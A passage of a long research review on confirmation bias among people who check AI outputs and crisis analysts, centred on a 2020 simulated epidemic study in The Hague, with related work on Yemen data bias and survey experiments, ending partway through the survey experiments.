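# Confirmation bias in human reviewers of AI outputs, and whether mindful debiasing reduces it

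## The question and the terms it uses

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and weigh information in ways that favour what one already believes. Psychologists have studied it since about 1960, often by giving students puzzles or choices on paper. It may also affect people who check the outputs of AI models, who may look for reasons to accept an answer without noticing that they are doing so. The question here is whether mindful debiasing, a habit of attention, reduces this bias.

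One proposal for such a habit comes from disaster response. *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* (Paulus, Fathi and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated epidemic in which experienced practitioners worked from faulty data and afterwards preferred information that supported the decisions they had already made. The paper suggests "mindful debiasing" as a remedy, which would make people more attentive to the context and content of information and to their own thinking. Debiasing is any attempt to reduce a bias, in data or in judgment, by training, instruction or a changed procedure. Mindfulness has two meanings in this literature, only one of which involves meditation. The paper did not test the remedy, so evidence on whether it works has to come from other studies, which differ in what they mean by bias and how they measure it.

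### Three forms of confirmation bias

In *Confirmation Bias*, a widely used review, Nickerson (1998) distinguished the bias from deliberate advocacy. A lawyer arguing one side of a case selects evidence on purpose, whereas confirmation bias is mostly unwitting. It affects people who want to keep a belief, but also people testing a claim in which they have no stake. The second case matters for reviewers, who will often have no personal interest in whether a particular AI answer is right.

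Confirmation bias can affect how people search for information, interpret it, and weigh it as evidence. Someone who fears an illness starts paying attention to bodily signals that most people ignore, and notices the ones that fit the feared disease. Supporters of two teams watch the same match and interpret it very differently. A gambler weighs evidence unevenly, taking wins at face value and explaining away losses, and so keeps overestimating the chance of winning.

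Nickerson used probability theory to describe how people should weigh evidence. Let H be a hypothesis and D an observation. How far D should change a person's belief in H depends on the likelihood ratio, P(D | H) / P(D | not H), which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. When the ratio is 1, the observation gives no information about H, however well it fits. People often consider only the numerator. Mind readers profit from this by giving customers descriptions that would fit nearly everyone.

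The same mistake is easy to make with an AI answer. Suppose a model writes clear, confident prose in 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. A reviewer who was 75% sure that an answer was right should be about 76% sure after seeing that it is clear and confident. A reviewer who considers only how well a right answer would read, and not how well a wrong one would, may take the prose as strong support.

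The forms do not always occur together. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reported three studies in which people's prior preferences did not affect which information they selected, but did lead them to evaluate information in favour of the option they preferred, both before and after they chose. A remedy that gets people to search more widely could therefore leave them evaluating what they find with as much bias as before.

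### How researchers measure it

In one family of measures, people test a rule. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a simple rule. The students had to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and after each set they heard whether it obeyed the rule. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A student who suspects "numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear that both obey. Every set that fits this guess also obeys the actual rule, so testing only such sets cannot expose the mistake. A set like 1, 2, 10 can expose it, because it obeys the rule but does not fit the guess.

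Six of the 29 students announced the correct rule without announcing a wrong one first. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. The six proposed an average of eight sets before answering, compared with fewer than four for students whose first answer was wrong. Far more of the six students' sets also conflicted with the reasons they had written down for earlier choices.

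Wason later devised a card version, which Nickerson also describes. Four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must pick the cards they need to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The correct choice is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4. Turning over the 4 is useless, because any letter on its back would be consistent with the rule.

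Items of this type are still in use. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, combined card problems with questions about how to identify the cause of an outcome, and scored each person from 0 (no biased answers) to 1 (all answers biased). For the questions they wrote about national risks, they reported a Cronbach's alpha (a gauge of how consistently a set of questions measures one thing) of 0.67 for the cause questions and 0.52 for the card problems. Researchers often ask for at least 0.7. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, a review, found no earlier study that had reported a reliable objective measure of confirmation bias. It tried a different task, in which people choose questions for a job candidate who is supposedly, for example, extroverted, and may favour questions that assume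 the candidate is.

Researchers also dispute what the rule-testing puzzles show. In 1962 Wetherick pointed out that a student who proposes 3, 5, 7 may be trying to confirm "going up by two" or to eliminate "even numbers", and that the set looks the same either way. Wason answered with further analyses and experiments, in which some participants understood the idea of falsifying a guess and many did not. Klayman and Ha later objected that testing a case one expects to fit can still produce a no, and is often a sensible way of asking questions. People who score better on these puzzles after training may therefore have learned a rule of logic without becoming fairer in how they treat evidence about their beliefs.

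In the other usual measure, people make a choice and then pick what to read about it. Jonas, Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues (2001), in *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions*, asked 36 students in Munich whether German health insurance should pay for alternative medicine. After making a preliminary decision, the students could request any of 16 expert statements, half of which supported their choice. A two-sentence summary showed which side each statement took. The bias score is the number of supporting statements requested minus the number of opposing ones. Students who saw all 16 summaries at once requested an average of 3.17 supporting and 2.39 opposing statements, a difference of 0.78. Students who saw the summaries two at a time, and read what they had requested before moving on, requested 5.28 supporting and 2.94 opposing statements, a difference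 of 2.33.

In a second experiment with 60 students, the larger gap came from seeing the summaries one after another, and reading the statements along the way made no reliable difference. Paulus and colleagues used the full-list version, with ten one-sentence summaries of datasets that did not exist. Five supported the participants' earlier decision about which district most needed help and five opposed it. For example, one summary reported many infected health workers in the district and its counterpart reported few. If the Munich result carries over, a full list understates the bias of people who see evidence piece by piece, as most reviewers do.

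Here participants know in advance which side each item is on, so Wetherick's objection does not apply. But the task measures only which material people ask for, not how they would have read the opposing material or whether reading it would have changed their decision. Asking for supporting material is also not a mistake in itself. When someone checks an AI answer, the outcome that matters is whether they accept a wrong answer, and neither kind of measure records that.

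### Data bias, automation bias and anchoring

Data bias is a systematic gap between a dataset and what it is meant to represent. It is a property of the data, so it can mislead even a fair-minded reader. Paulus and colleagues give an example from the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 in Sierra Leone, where the areas with officially reported cases matched the areas with mobile phone coverage. Poor access and missing phone coverage had hampered reporting, so a lack of reported cases in an area could mean either that few people were infected or that infections went unreported.

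Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe automation bias as a tendency to assume that machine-generated solutions are correct and to give contradictory information too little attention. They treat confirmation bias as the more general inclination. The two can be hard to separate in practice, because a reviewer who believes the model is usually right can search for, interpret and weigh evidence in ways that favour that belief. They are easier to distinguish when the reviewer has already reached a different answer from the model's, since confirmation bias then favours the reviewer's answer and automation bias favours the model's. If an experiment shows people the AI answer before they have thought about the question, its results usually can't distinguish between the two biases.

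Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, list it separately from confirmation bias, which they define by how people gather and interpret evidence about a hypothesis. An analyst who hears an early estimate of 40 cases in an outbreak may settle on a figure too close to 40 without believing anything in particular about the outbreak. Confirmation bias requires a belief or hypothesis for the person to protect. According to a 2005 report to the US president on Iraq intelligence, which Morewedge and colleagues quote, analysts were so sure that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction that they often discounted contrary data as probably false.

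### Who does what in a crisis

Crisis information management means collecting, cleaning and analysing data in an emergency to inform decisions. It starts with working out which data a response needs and ends with maps, tables, graphs and one-page summaries, which Paulus and colleagues call information products. Much of this work happens in ordinary spreadsheets because many humanitarian organisations cannot afford anything more elaborate.

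When a disaster strikes suddenly, these organisations often bring in external analysts. Many are volunteers who work remotely through groups such as the Standby Task Force and specialise in mapping, social media or data analysis. The analysts turn raw data into information products. Decision-makers, such as relief coordinators or government advisers, combine these products with their own experience and what partners tell them, then decide where to send people and supplies.

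This arrangement is based partly on the hope that extra analysts will have time to find gaps that a hurried decision-maker would miss. It also puts analysts between the decision-maker and the data. A decision-maker looking at a finished map sees a number for each district, but won't learn that half the records were missing unless an analyst mentions it or someone asks.

### What reviewers of AI outputs do

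In this report, a reviewer is a person who checks, grades, corrects or approves an AI model's output. Reviewing jobs differ mainly in what the reviewer can check the output against.

Some reviewers score a model's answers or say which of two is better, and developers use those judgments to train the model towards answers that people rate highly. Approving a wrong answer can therefore do more harm than letting through a single error, because the model is trained on that judgment. Reviewing gets harder as models improve, because their answers may draw on knowledge the reviewer lacks. Researchers in the field of scalable oversight look for ways people can still judge such models.

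Recchia and colleagues say that confirmation bias in reviewing AI outputs would stay low if the judge had no prior leaning and did not know which answer the model favours. They doubt that these conditions will often hold in practice. Reviewers may well see the output before or while they evaluate it, and even highly trained reviewers may assume that the model is very competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it.

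Reviewers of extracted facts have a firmer basis for judgment. A model reads documents and fills in a table, say of dates, doses or case numbers, and the reviewer compares the entries with the source passages. Reviewers can use the source to determine whether the table is right, provided they open it and also look for what the model left out. Omissions are harder to catch than wrong entries because there is no entry to check against the source.

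Code reviewers read a change that a model has proposed, run tests on it, and then accept it, reject it or send it back. The test results do not depend on the reviewer's opinion, but someone has to choose the tests, and that person can make the same mistake as Wason's students. A programmer who tries only the inputs that the new code was written to handle may see every test pass and miss the inputs on which it fails.

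In medicine, a model may mark a suspicious area on a scan or suggest a diagnosis, and a clinician decides whether to follow the advice. Clinicians have their own expertise and often form their own first impression of the case, so confirmation bias can favor either that impression or the model's advice. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rosbach and others, who observed confirmation bias when AI was introduced into computational pathology, the computer-aided reading of tissue samples. The clinician may act on the advice before a further test or the course of the illness confirms the diagnosis.

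## The crisis simulation with experienced analysts and decision-makers

The simulated epidemic took place in January 2020 at a campus of Delft University of Technology in The Hague. Paulus and colleagues wanted to know whether extra analysts help a crisis team find and correct data bias, how analysts and decision-makers handle biased data together, and whether confirmation bias carries a mistaken assumption from one decision into the next. Analysts first worked on the data for two and a half hours. Decision-makers then joined them for an hour to place treatment centres, and a short survey followed. The researchers call the study exploratory, meaning it should suggest explanations for later studies to test.

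### Participants, scenario and data

Of the 24 participants, 21 had experience of crisis response. Eleven of these were analysts from organisations such as MapAction, the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team and the Standby Task Force. The other ten were decision-makers, including a Red Cross relief coordinator, an infectious disease doctor from a municipal health service and a senior adviser from the Dutch foreign ministry. The remaining three participants were students with no experience, whom the researchers added because real crisis teams often have to absorb newcomers. The researchers recruited through contacts from their earlier projects. They looked for several skills, including the ability to merge tables in Excel or a similar program, which turned out to be the skill the task needed most.

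The participants formed three groups of seven to nine people, each responsible for one fictional country. The disease was spreading in all three countries at once, and each group had to decide which districts should get treatment centres. The data came from the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The researchers renamed the countries and districts, raised the number of infections and compressed the outbreak into four months. They changed the data because some participants had worked on the real epidemic and might have recognised the figures, and because the original files were too large for an afternoon's work.

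Each group received a table of infections with one row per reported case, a table of health facilities, population figures and maps. The infection tables held about 1,760 cases for the country called Noruwi, 1,720 for Reloupe and 3,140 for Republic. Every analyst had a laptop and their own copy of the files in a personal online folder. The researchers did not assure participants that the data were complete, and told them to treat the exercise as a real epidemic, with the problems that brings.

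### How the researchers hid the worst-hit district

The researchers planted the data bias with a technique adapted from hidden-profile experiments, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. In these experiments, a group must choose between options, and the experimenter gives some facts to everyone and others to only one member each. Suppose three people must choose between A and B. All three know the same three advantages of A. Option B has six advantages, but each person knows a different two. Everyone therefore arrives preferring A, by three advantages to two, although the group collectively knows six advantages of B. The "hidden profile" is the full picture of B, which appears only if members pool what they know. Groups usually talk too much about shared facts and too little about facts that only one member has, and so choose the worse option.

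In the simulation, the hidden fact was the number of cases in one district of each country. In Noruwi this district was Niprusxem, which had 5 cases in the first month, 20 in the second, 125 in the third and 160 in the fourth. Its total of 310 was the highest of the 14 districts. But no analyst had the figures for all four months. One copy of the infection table included only Niprusxem's cases from the first month, another only those from the second, and so on. Every copy had complete figures for the other 13 districts, so Lemau, which was really second with 240 cases, always appeared to be the most affected.

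The monthly figures that Paulus and colleagues published let us work out how Niprusxem looked in each copy. The last column shows how many beds the district would get if a group divided 100 beds in proportion to reported cases. The groups did not have to use this rule, but it gives an idea of how much the reported cases could affect the district's share.

| Infection table used | Cases in Niprusxem | Rank among 14 districts | Beds out of 100 |
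|---|---|---|---|
| Month-1 copy | 5 | 14th | 0 |
| Month-2 copy | 20 | 14th | 1 |
| Month-3 copy | 125 | 5th | 8 |
| Month-4 copy | 160 | 5th | 10 |
| All copies merged | 310 | 1st | 18 |

The paper describes Niprusxem as having the fewest cases in the biased datasets, but its own figures show this only in the copies for months 1 and 2. In the other two copies, the district looks fairly badly hit, and a group using one of them might still have sent it a treatment centre. The damage the planted bias could do therefore depended on whose copy a group used.

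Each copy also contained a clue that did not require comparing files, because Niprusxem's case counts would be strange in a spreading epidemic. In the month-1 copy, it had five cases and then none for three months, while cases rose steeply everywhere else. In the month-4 copy, it had no cases for three months and then 160.

The correct way to combine the four copies of the table was to keep one set of rows for the 13 complete districts and add the Niprusxem rows from all four copies. An analyst who stacked the four copies would have counted every other district four times, and Niprusxem would have come seventh. Deleting identical rows afterwards would not have solved this, because the rows listed only details such as the district, the month and whether the case was confirmed, so two different patients could have identical rows. Still, anyone who knew that the copies differed only in Niprusxem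 could have added up its four counts by hand.

The researchers planted a second gap in the table of health facilities. One analyst in each group had the number of beds at each facility, while everyone else had that column empty. This imitated the original Ebola data, which lacked detailed capacity figures for 58% of entries. A group needed both corrections to place its centres well, because a district with many cases and many free beds may need less help than one with somewhat fewer cases and no hospital.

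The simulation differed from the usual hidden-profile experiment in ways that made the gaps easier to find. Participants normally study their information alone before the discussion, so they may already have settled on an option. In the simulation, they could talk from the beginning, keep all their materials, and work with the data throughout instead of relying on memory.

### What the analysts noticed and what they did about it

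All three groups discovered that their infection data differed. In Noruwi, an analyst looking up Niprusxem found that he had data only for month 2, thought this strange and asked to see a colleague's data. A second analyst had data only for month 3, and a third only for month 4. "We have different datasets!" one of them concluded. One group noticed the problem early and told the other two.

None of the groups corrected it. Each made its maps and tables from a single member's copy and presented too few cases for the worst-hit district. This is the study's firmest result because the researchers saved the files from the laptops and could check the numbers against the full data, without having to interpret conversations.

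Within the first half hour, one analyst suggested that everybody upload their data to a shared drive so that he could merge the files. In some cases, though, one member uploaded a copy of the data and the rest of the group used it as their common source from then on. This removed the disagreement between the files but left the errors in place. It also removed the most obvious sign of trouble, since everyone in the group now saw the same wrong number.

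One observer per group took notes, which the researchers sorted into categories such as "data work", "data sharing" and "debias behavior". The last category included remarks like a suggestion to merge the data or a question about why the copies differed. The researchers calculated each category's share of the activity in each half hour. Attempts to correct the data appeared in the first half hour and declined in the second. They rose to a modest peak in the fourth, when the groups recognised that their data were still biased, and declined in the last half hour as the groups turned to interpretation and recommendations. Near the end, an analyst remarked that data quality was questionable but that there was no point in going into data analysis with 20 minutes left.

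Paulus and colleagues write in their discussion that efforts to correct data are particularly strong when a group starts working together. In this stage, however, those efforts peaked late. The analysts returned to the problem after about an hour and a half and then dropped it for good.

These percentages are weaker evidence than the saved files. An observer following four or five analysts has to choose whom to listen to, and the researchers acknowledge that this can distort the record. They tried to limit this by briefing the observers and giving them a standard form. According to *Virtual Operations Support Teams in Disaster Management* (Fathi, 2023), Paulus developed the datasets and survey questions and did the first round of coding, then discussed and adjusted it with Fathi, who had designed the observation method. Paulus therefore coded the notes knowing where the bias was and what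 the study was looking for. The paper reports no measure of agreement between independent coders.

The outcome was different for the second planted gap, where no group noticed that one of its members had the missing bed numbers. The groups focused their information products on the outbreak and largely ignored existing hospital capacity.

The paper does not examine why the groups found one gap and missed the other, but the form of the gaps may have mattered. When two analysts compare their infection tables and see different numbers for the same district, at least one number must be wrong. An empty column creates no such conflict, and analysts who had worked in real emergencies would have seen many empty columns and could reasonably assume that nobody had the figures. The one person with a full column had no particular reason to suspect that the others lacked it.

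The groups did not notice the problem with the bed numbers, and closer attention to the data might have helped them. They did notice the problem with the infections but failed to act on it, so it is less clear that more attention would have changed the outcome. Someone needed to spend a few minutes combining the copies while the rest of the group waited for the result.

### Why noticing did not lead to correction

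Paulus and colleagues' main explanation is time pressure. In their account, the analysts felt a strong need to deliver something decision-makers could use, and settled for data that seemed good enough. The remark about the last 20 minutes supports this, but at least one group knew about the problem early in the two-and-a-half-hour session. Although a deadline can explain why nobody started merging at the end, it explains the first two hours only if the analysts felt rushed from the beginning. That is possible, since according to the notes they hurried to download their files and load them into their preferred programs.

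A second explanation, based on that hurry, is the "law of the instrument", the tendency to rely too much on a familiar tool. Analysts who opened their own copy in their own software became absorbed in it and paid less attention to what others had. The researchers also suggest groupthink, in which members of a group avoid disagreement to preserve harmony. This seems the weakest of the three explanations, because the analysts said openly that their datasets differed, and one group went to tell the others. Groupthink might still explain why nobody objected once the group had adopted a single member's file.

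Another, simpler possibility is that nobody was responsible for the merge. Lack of ability is an unlikely reason, because the researchers had recruited for that skill and each group had several people who could do it. But a job that anyone can do may be left undone if no one is assigned to it. As the deadline approached, the groups did assign individual members to produce maps, graphs and tables, and those members produced them.

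The study cannot separate these explanations because every group worked under the same conditions. Giving some groups more time would have tested the effect of time pressure, and designating a data checker in some groups would have tested whether unclear responsibility was the problem. The artificial setting may also have contributed. Participants who find that an organiser has given them different files may assume it is a mistake in the exercise or a limitation they are supposed to accept.

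Three failures out of three are also weak evidence of how common such failures are. If groups like these left the data uncorrected only 37% of the time, all three would still do so in about one simulation in 20. This calculation assumes that the groups worked independently, but here one group had told the others what it had found. The result does show that capable people can know their data is faulty, have the means to correct it, and still pass the faulty figures on.

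Paulus and colleagues put this more generally when they write that "awareness of bias does not automatically lead to bias mitigation". But the participants were aware of a fault in the data. Nothing in the first stage shows that they were aware of any bias in their own thinking, and nobody warned them about one. The finding therefore doesn't settle whether people who know about their own confirmation bias can resist it.

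Confirmation bias also isn't needed to explain why the analysts failed to merge the files. A group could settle on one copy for convenience, without any belief about which district was worst affected. The participants formed that belief mainly in the second stage.

### Placing the treatment centres

Decision-makers joined the three groups for the second stage. The analysts briefed them with the maps and tables they had made, and together they had 60 minutes to place treatment centres on a printed map. Each small building block represented a centre with ten beds, and there were too few to equip every district.

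One decision-maker soon asked why some areas on the map were empty, and an analyst answered that the data were "not very clean; possibly underreporting". When another decision-maker asked whether the data could be trusted, the same analyst said that group members had had different datasets. The analysts could have corrected the figures at this point, because the missing cases were on their laptops. But those who had the missing data did not offer it, and the decision-makers did not insist on seeing it before pressing for a decision about the centres.

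The mention of underreporting may have made the problem seem harder to fix than it was. Finding unreported cases in a real epidemic means sending people into the field, which can take days, but the cases missing from these maps were in the group's own files. A decision-maker who heard only that the data were unreliable could not have known this, and might reasonably have concluded that the group would have to work with the data it had.

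One decision-maker defended acting on very little data by saying that "indecision kills". This is reasonable as a general rule for epidemics, since opening a treatment centre late may lead to more deaths than opening it in the second-best district. Paulus (2023) adds in *Bias and debiasing in data-driven crisis decision-making*, a dissertation that includes the study as a chapter, that fast decisions may help to meet people's needs sooner but risk being ill-informed. In this case the trade-off was small, because combining the infection figures would have taken a few minutes of the hour once the group had established which months each member held.

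According to the observers' notes, the groups discussed the limits of the data most in the first quarter of the hour. They then discussed them less, with a slight increase at the end. From the second quarter onwards, the main topic was where to put the centres, which reached 35% of the discussion in the third. Participants kept saying they needed more data, although the researchers had told them no more would come. Throughout the hour, they spent more time interpreting the situation than interpreting the data, which the researchers attribute to decision-makers relying on their previous experience.

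The undiscovered gap in the bed numbers affected this stage too. The decision-makers placed ten-bed centres without knowing how many beds the districts already had. Nobody had given them detailed figures, and they didn't have the conflicting numbers that might have prompted a question.

It is harder to judge how bad the resulting decisions were. Paulus and colleagues call them flawed, but do not list where each group put its centres or compare the placements with a plan based on the full data. Cases were not the only consideration, since one group also wanted centres along the border. A group that gave top priority to Lemau, which ranked first in all the copies for Noruwi, would have made a mistake, because Lemau was only the second most affected district in the merged data. But it would still have sent help to a place that badly needed it. Leaving Niprusxem with nothing would have done more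 harm, and a group would have had more reason to do so with the month-1 copy than with the month-4 copy.

### The survey of new datasets

After the second stage, the participants filled in an online survey on the spot. It listed the ten dataset summaries, five for and five against their earlier decision, and used "District X" for the district their group had judged most critical. Participants could request as many datasets as they liked, but the survey included a reminder that their time and resources for evaluating the data were limited.

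The researchers analysed 17 responses. On average, participants chose 2.94 supporting datasets and 1.82 opposing ones. That is 50 supporting and 31 opposing choices in total, so about 62% were supporting. The number of opposing datasets varied considerably between participants, with a standard deviation of 1.88.

The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether chance could explain the gap. This involves ranking the differences between each person's two counts by size and seeing whether the larger ones mostly point in the same direction. The result was z = -2.537 and p = .011. If people had no leaning either way, a result at least this lopsided would turn up in about one in 90 studies.

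The test assumes that the 17 people answered independently, which is doubtful because they belonged to three groups, and the members of each group had already discussed the district they were now judging. The 17 people had at most three decisions to defend between them. If something in one group's discussion led its members to favor supporting data, the test would count that influence several times. Treating each group's average as a single observation would avoid this, but the p-value could then be no lower than .25, even if all three groups leaned the same way. The p-value of .011 therefore probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

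The paper also doesn't explain why it analysed 17 people when 24 took part. Paulus reports 22 participants in the dissertation's summary and 24 in the chapter. If the seven missing people had all answered, they would have needed to choose 19 more opposing than supporting datasets in total, or nearly three more each, to cancel out the average gap, which would have been a strong reversal. A weaker leaning towards opposing data could still have made the result statistically unclear.

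Another problem is that, in at least the pair of datasets about infected health workers, the dataset that supported the group's decision also contained the bad news, since it reported many infections. Relief workers may prefer to hear about infected colleagues because they have to act on that information, whatever they decided earlier. The researchers could have separated these two motives by asking some participants about a district that their group had given a low priority, so that good news would have supported the decision. If those participants had mostly requested good news, confirmation bias would have been the better explanation.

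People can also request supporting data for practical reasons. A team that has just committed its centres to a district needs details about that district to run them. However, the two datasets about health workers contradicted each other, so at least one had to be misleading, and a careful analyst would want to see both. The task recorded which datasets people requested but not why, so the same requests could come from someone planning the next step or someone avoiding unwelcome evidence.

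Despite these doubts, the direction of the result is believable because it agrees with earlier work. The Munich students who saw all their summaries at once also asked for more supporting than opposing statements, with a gap of 0.78 compared with 1.12 here. The tasks differed in length and topic, so the gaps are only loosely comparable. The similarity suggests that experience in crisis response had not removed the tendency, but it can't show whether experience had reduced it, because no novices did the same survey after the same exercise.

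The Munich comparison also weakens Paulus and colleagues' broader claim that data bias and confirmation bias can reinforce each other. The students in Munich showed the same leaning without any faulty data, so the participants in The Hague might have favoured supporting datasets just as much if their infection tables had been complete and their decisions correct. The study had no control group with complete data to test this.

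### Whether the study found a vicious cycle

According to Paulus and colleagues, biased data lead to a biased decision, and the people who made it then look for information that supports it. That information strengthens their mistaken assumption and shapes the next decision. The researchers call this a vicious cycle and suggest mindful debiasing as a way to break it.

The simulation covered only part of the cycle. The decision-makers received biased data and used them to place the treatment centres, and the survey afterwards found a preference for supporting information. The exercise ended before anyone had read new data. The researchers did not report how sure people were of their choice before and after the survey. The groups also had no chance to move a centre in response to new information, so it is unknown whether they would have refused.

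This missing part could have broken the cycle or continued it. On average, participants requested almost two of the five opposing datasets, and a single convincing one might have changed a group's mind. The preference for supporting data would then have slowed the correction without preventing it. Or participants might have dismissed the opposing data as unreliable, which would have been easy to justify because everyone knew the data in the exercise were poor. The three stages each happened once, so a repeating cycle is a plausible inference that the researchers did not observe.

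The claim that extra analysts do not solve the problem of data bias has a similar weakness. Every group had extra analysts, so the study had no comparison group without them. The design also created the gap in the infection data by dividing one complete table among several analysts. In a real epidemic, the missing cases are often unrecorded, as in the areas of Sierra Leone without phone coverage, and more analysts might help by working out where to look for them. But these groups failed to combine data they already had, which is a discouraging sign for the harder job of collecting missing data.

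Testing for a cycle would take at least one more round, in which groups received the datasets they had asked for and could revise their placements. Some groups would need complete data from the start, so that the researchers could compare how readily groups changed right and wrong decisions. As a next step, Paulus instead recommends observing analysts and decision-makers during real operations or large training exercises, and notes that such observations have not yet validated the findings.

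## Field and survey evidence on bias in crisis analysis

The simulation involved 24 people on one afternoon, so its results should be compared with other kinds of evidence. Researchers have interviewed aid workers about the data they use, collected diaries from decision-makers in the field, and tested for several biases in online surveys. Their studies support the claim that crisis data are often biased and stay that way. The evidence on confirmation bias is less clear, and researchers did not find it when they tested crisis experts for it in a survey.

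### Biased data in Yemen

The war in Yemen began in 2014 and left about 20 million of the country's 30 million people in need of aid. Paulus, de Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing data bias in crisis information management*, examined how organisations there collect and use data. Paulus interviewed 25 analysts and managers online between January and April 2021. Eleven worked for UN agencies or international charities, nine for Yemeni organisations and five for donor agencies. The researchers also read 47 reports and datasets from the response. They labelled every data problem they found, grouped the labels, and separated random errors, such as typing mistakes, from problems that pushed the data in one direction. This left four types of data bias.

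They call the first type political bias. The authorities, especially the Houthis who control the north, decided which surveys could go ahead and tried to place their own staff in survey teams. Donors and agency leaders also applied pressure. One interviewee who had spent six months collecting data said that "the numbers have been crunched 17 times" because the results did not satisfy them. People who rework figures this way do so knowingly, so this is closer to the deliberate advocacy that Nickerson distinguished from confirmation bias.

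In Yemen, fighting and refused permits kept survey teams out of many areas. This created accessibility bias in the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a standard assessment that ranks areas by their need for emergency food. According to one interviewee, that year's IPC assessments covered only the southern governorates, where about 30% of the population lives. Humanitarian Practice Network's *The challenges of humanitarian information and analysis* describes famine analysis in Yemen as relying almost entirely on the IPC, so few other sources could fill the gap.

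Topical bias means that some subjects hardly appear in the data. Authorities made organisations remove survey questions about sexual violence, domestic abuse and the recruitment of children as soldiers. Large organisations also ran the largest surveys, and chose subjects within their own mandates. One data specialist complained of an "obsession with food insecurity" and doubted that it was the biggest issue. Sampling bias came from the choice of whom to ask. One assessment team questioned 53 people in what it called a random sample, and 87% of them were men.

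Sixteen of the 25 interviewees described political influence on data, compared with three of the 47 documents. Paulus had asked about "challenges" and "issues" rather than "bias", which makes it less likely that he prompted these answers. But he used only English-speaking interviewees and English documents, so the study may have missed problems that were more obvious to Yemenis working in Arabic.

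The overall direction of the errors is also unclear. An assessment that leaves out most of the population will miss many hungry people. Yet the Sana'a Center, a Yemeni think tank, argued in 2022 that aid organisations had used partial and biased data to support exaggerated accounts of the crisis, which helped them raise money. Some figures could be too low and others too high. A reader who knows that a dataset is biased may therefore still not know whether to adjust its numbers up or down.

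### How the gaps were reinforced

In Yemen, field organisations collect data and send them to their headquarters, which use them to allocate staff and ask donors for money. Paulus and his co-authors describe a loop in which donors are reluctant to fund work on a problem without evidence, but collecting the evidence can itself require funding. To collect evidence on domestic abuse, for example, an organisation may first need to pay for shelters and psychological support for the people it interviews. Meanwhile, donors fund data collection on their existing priorities, which strengthens the case for funding those priorities again.

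This loop can occur without confirmation bias, because a donor who weighed all the available evidence fairly would still give too little to a problem that nobody had been able to measure. In the simulation, however, participants could choose between supporting and opposing information, and they chose more of the supporting kind. Both studies describe cycles that keep biased data in use, but they are not evidence of the same cause.

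The closest finding to confirmation bias in Yemen was what the researchers call wishful thinking, which they found in four interviews. One interviewee described people assuming that data were correct because the data fitted a model of understanding. Another mentioned organisations relying on their partners' analysis without examining the raw data. A third said that organisations left known errors uncorrected for fear of exposing their own shortcomings. Analysts in the simulation also passed on a fault they had noticed, but because of a deadline rather than concern for their reputation.

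Interviews are good evidence for some of the causal steps. If an official strikes a question from a survey, it is clear without an experiment why the answers are missing. The later steps are harder to establish. The researchers inferred that biases spread between organisations partly because people at every level reported data problems, but they did not trace a particular error from a field survey to a donor's decision. Their account of what donors fund and demand is based on five interviewees. Donors might also neglect a topic for political reasons, and keep neglecting it even if they had good data. Following several topics over a few budget years would show whether gaps in the data came before cuts in funding. Paulus lists validating the cycle as a task for future research.

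Computer models could add another step to the loop. Paulus, de Vries and Van de Walle (2019), in *Effects of data ambiguity and cognitive biases*, discuss algorithms that predict how many food rations an area will need. A model trained on data with missing areas has the same gap. They also suggest, as a proposal for research and not a finding, that decision-makers may ignore or misread a model's results even when its data are reliable.

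### Fieldwork and diaries

Comes (2016), in *Cognitive biases in humanitarian sensemaking and decision-making lessons from field research*, studied aid workers' decisions more directly, combining a literature review with fieldwork in three disasters. She warned that "digital responders", the remote volunteers who analyse data, may be subject to the same biases they are supposed to correct, because they work far from the decisions and have no structured way to learn what the decision-makers want to achieve. This is consistent with the simulation, in which the extra analysts did not correct the data. She also identified areas in which remote volunteers can probably help, so her conclusion is more favourable to them than the simulation alone would suggest.

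ReliefWeb's *Beyond Assumptions* presents a study in which humanitarian decision-makers recorded their decisions in a phone app. Fifty-five people in eight countries or regions began the study and 32 finished, and together they submitted 1,035 decisions. They described 80% as urgent but only 38% as made in uncertain conditions. People who collected more information did not rate their decisions as better. The study also lists "tunnel vision" and path dependency, in which earlier choices restrict later ones, among the things that can stop people from noticing that they need to make a new decision.

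These results are hard to use as evidence about bias because the participants judged the quality of their own decisions. Someone who had collected only supporting information might well feel that the decision had gone well. The participants also rated more urgent decisions as better. This seems to contradict the idea that time pressure harms judgment, but people may just be more forgiving of decisions they had to make quickly, or urgent problems may more often have an obvious answer.

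Říkovský, in *Unintended failures*, used interviews with relief workers to identify biases that may occur when they assess what people need. Such interviews can show which situations workers find difficult, but they are less suited to measuring confirmation bias, since people are mostly unaware of it as it happens.

### Survey experiments with three groups

Paulus, de Vries and colleagues (2022) measured biases directly in *The influence of cognitive bias on crisis decision-making*. They ran online experiments between March and June 2021 with 460 members of the public, 50 government and non-profit workers, and 21 crisis experts who averaged almost 11 years' experience. The first two groups came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and received up to $1.50. The experts responded to social media posts and were unpaid. All three groups did tasks on four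 biases, including confirmation bias.

The framing task tested whether wording changes a choice. Participants chose between two responses to COVID-19, one with a certain outcome and one with a probable outcome. About half read descriptions of the outcomes in terms of lives saved, and the rest in terms of lives lost. In the anchoring task, participants estimated the average COVID-19 funding the UN had allocated per country, after seeing either the smallest actual allocation ($60,000) or the largest ($58 million).

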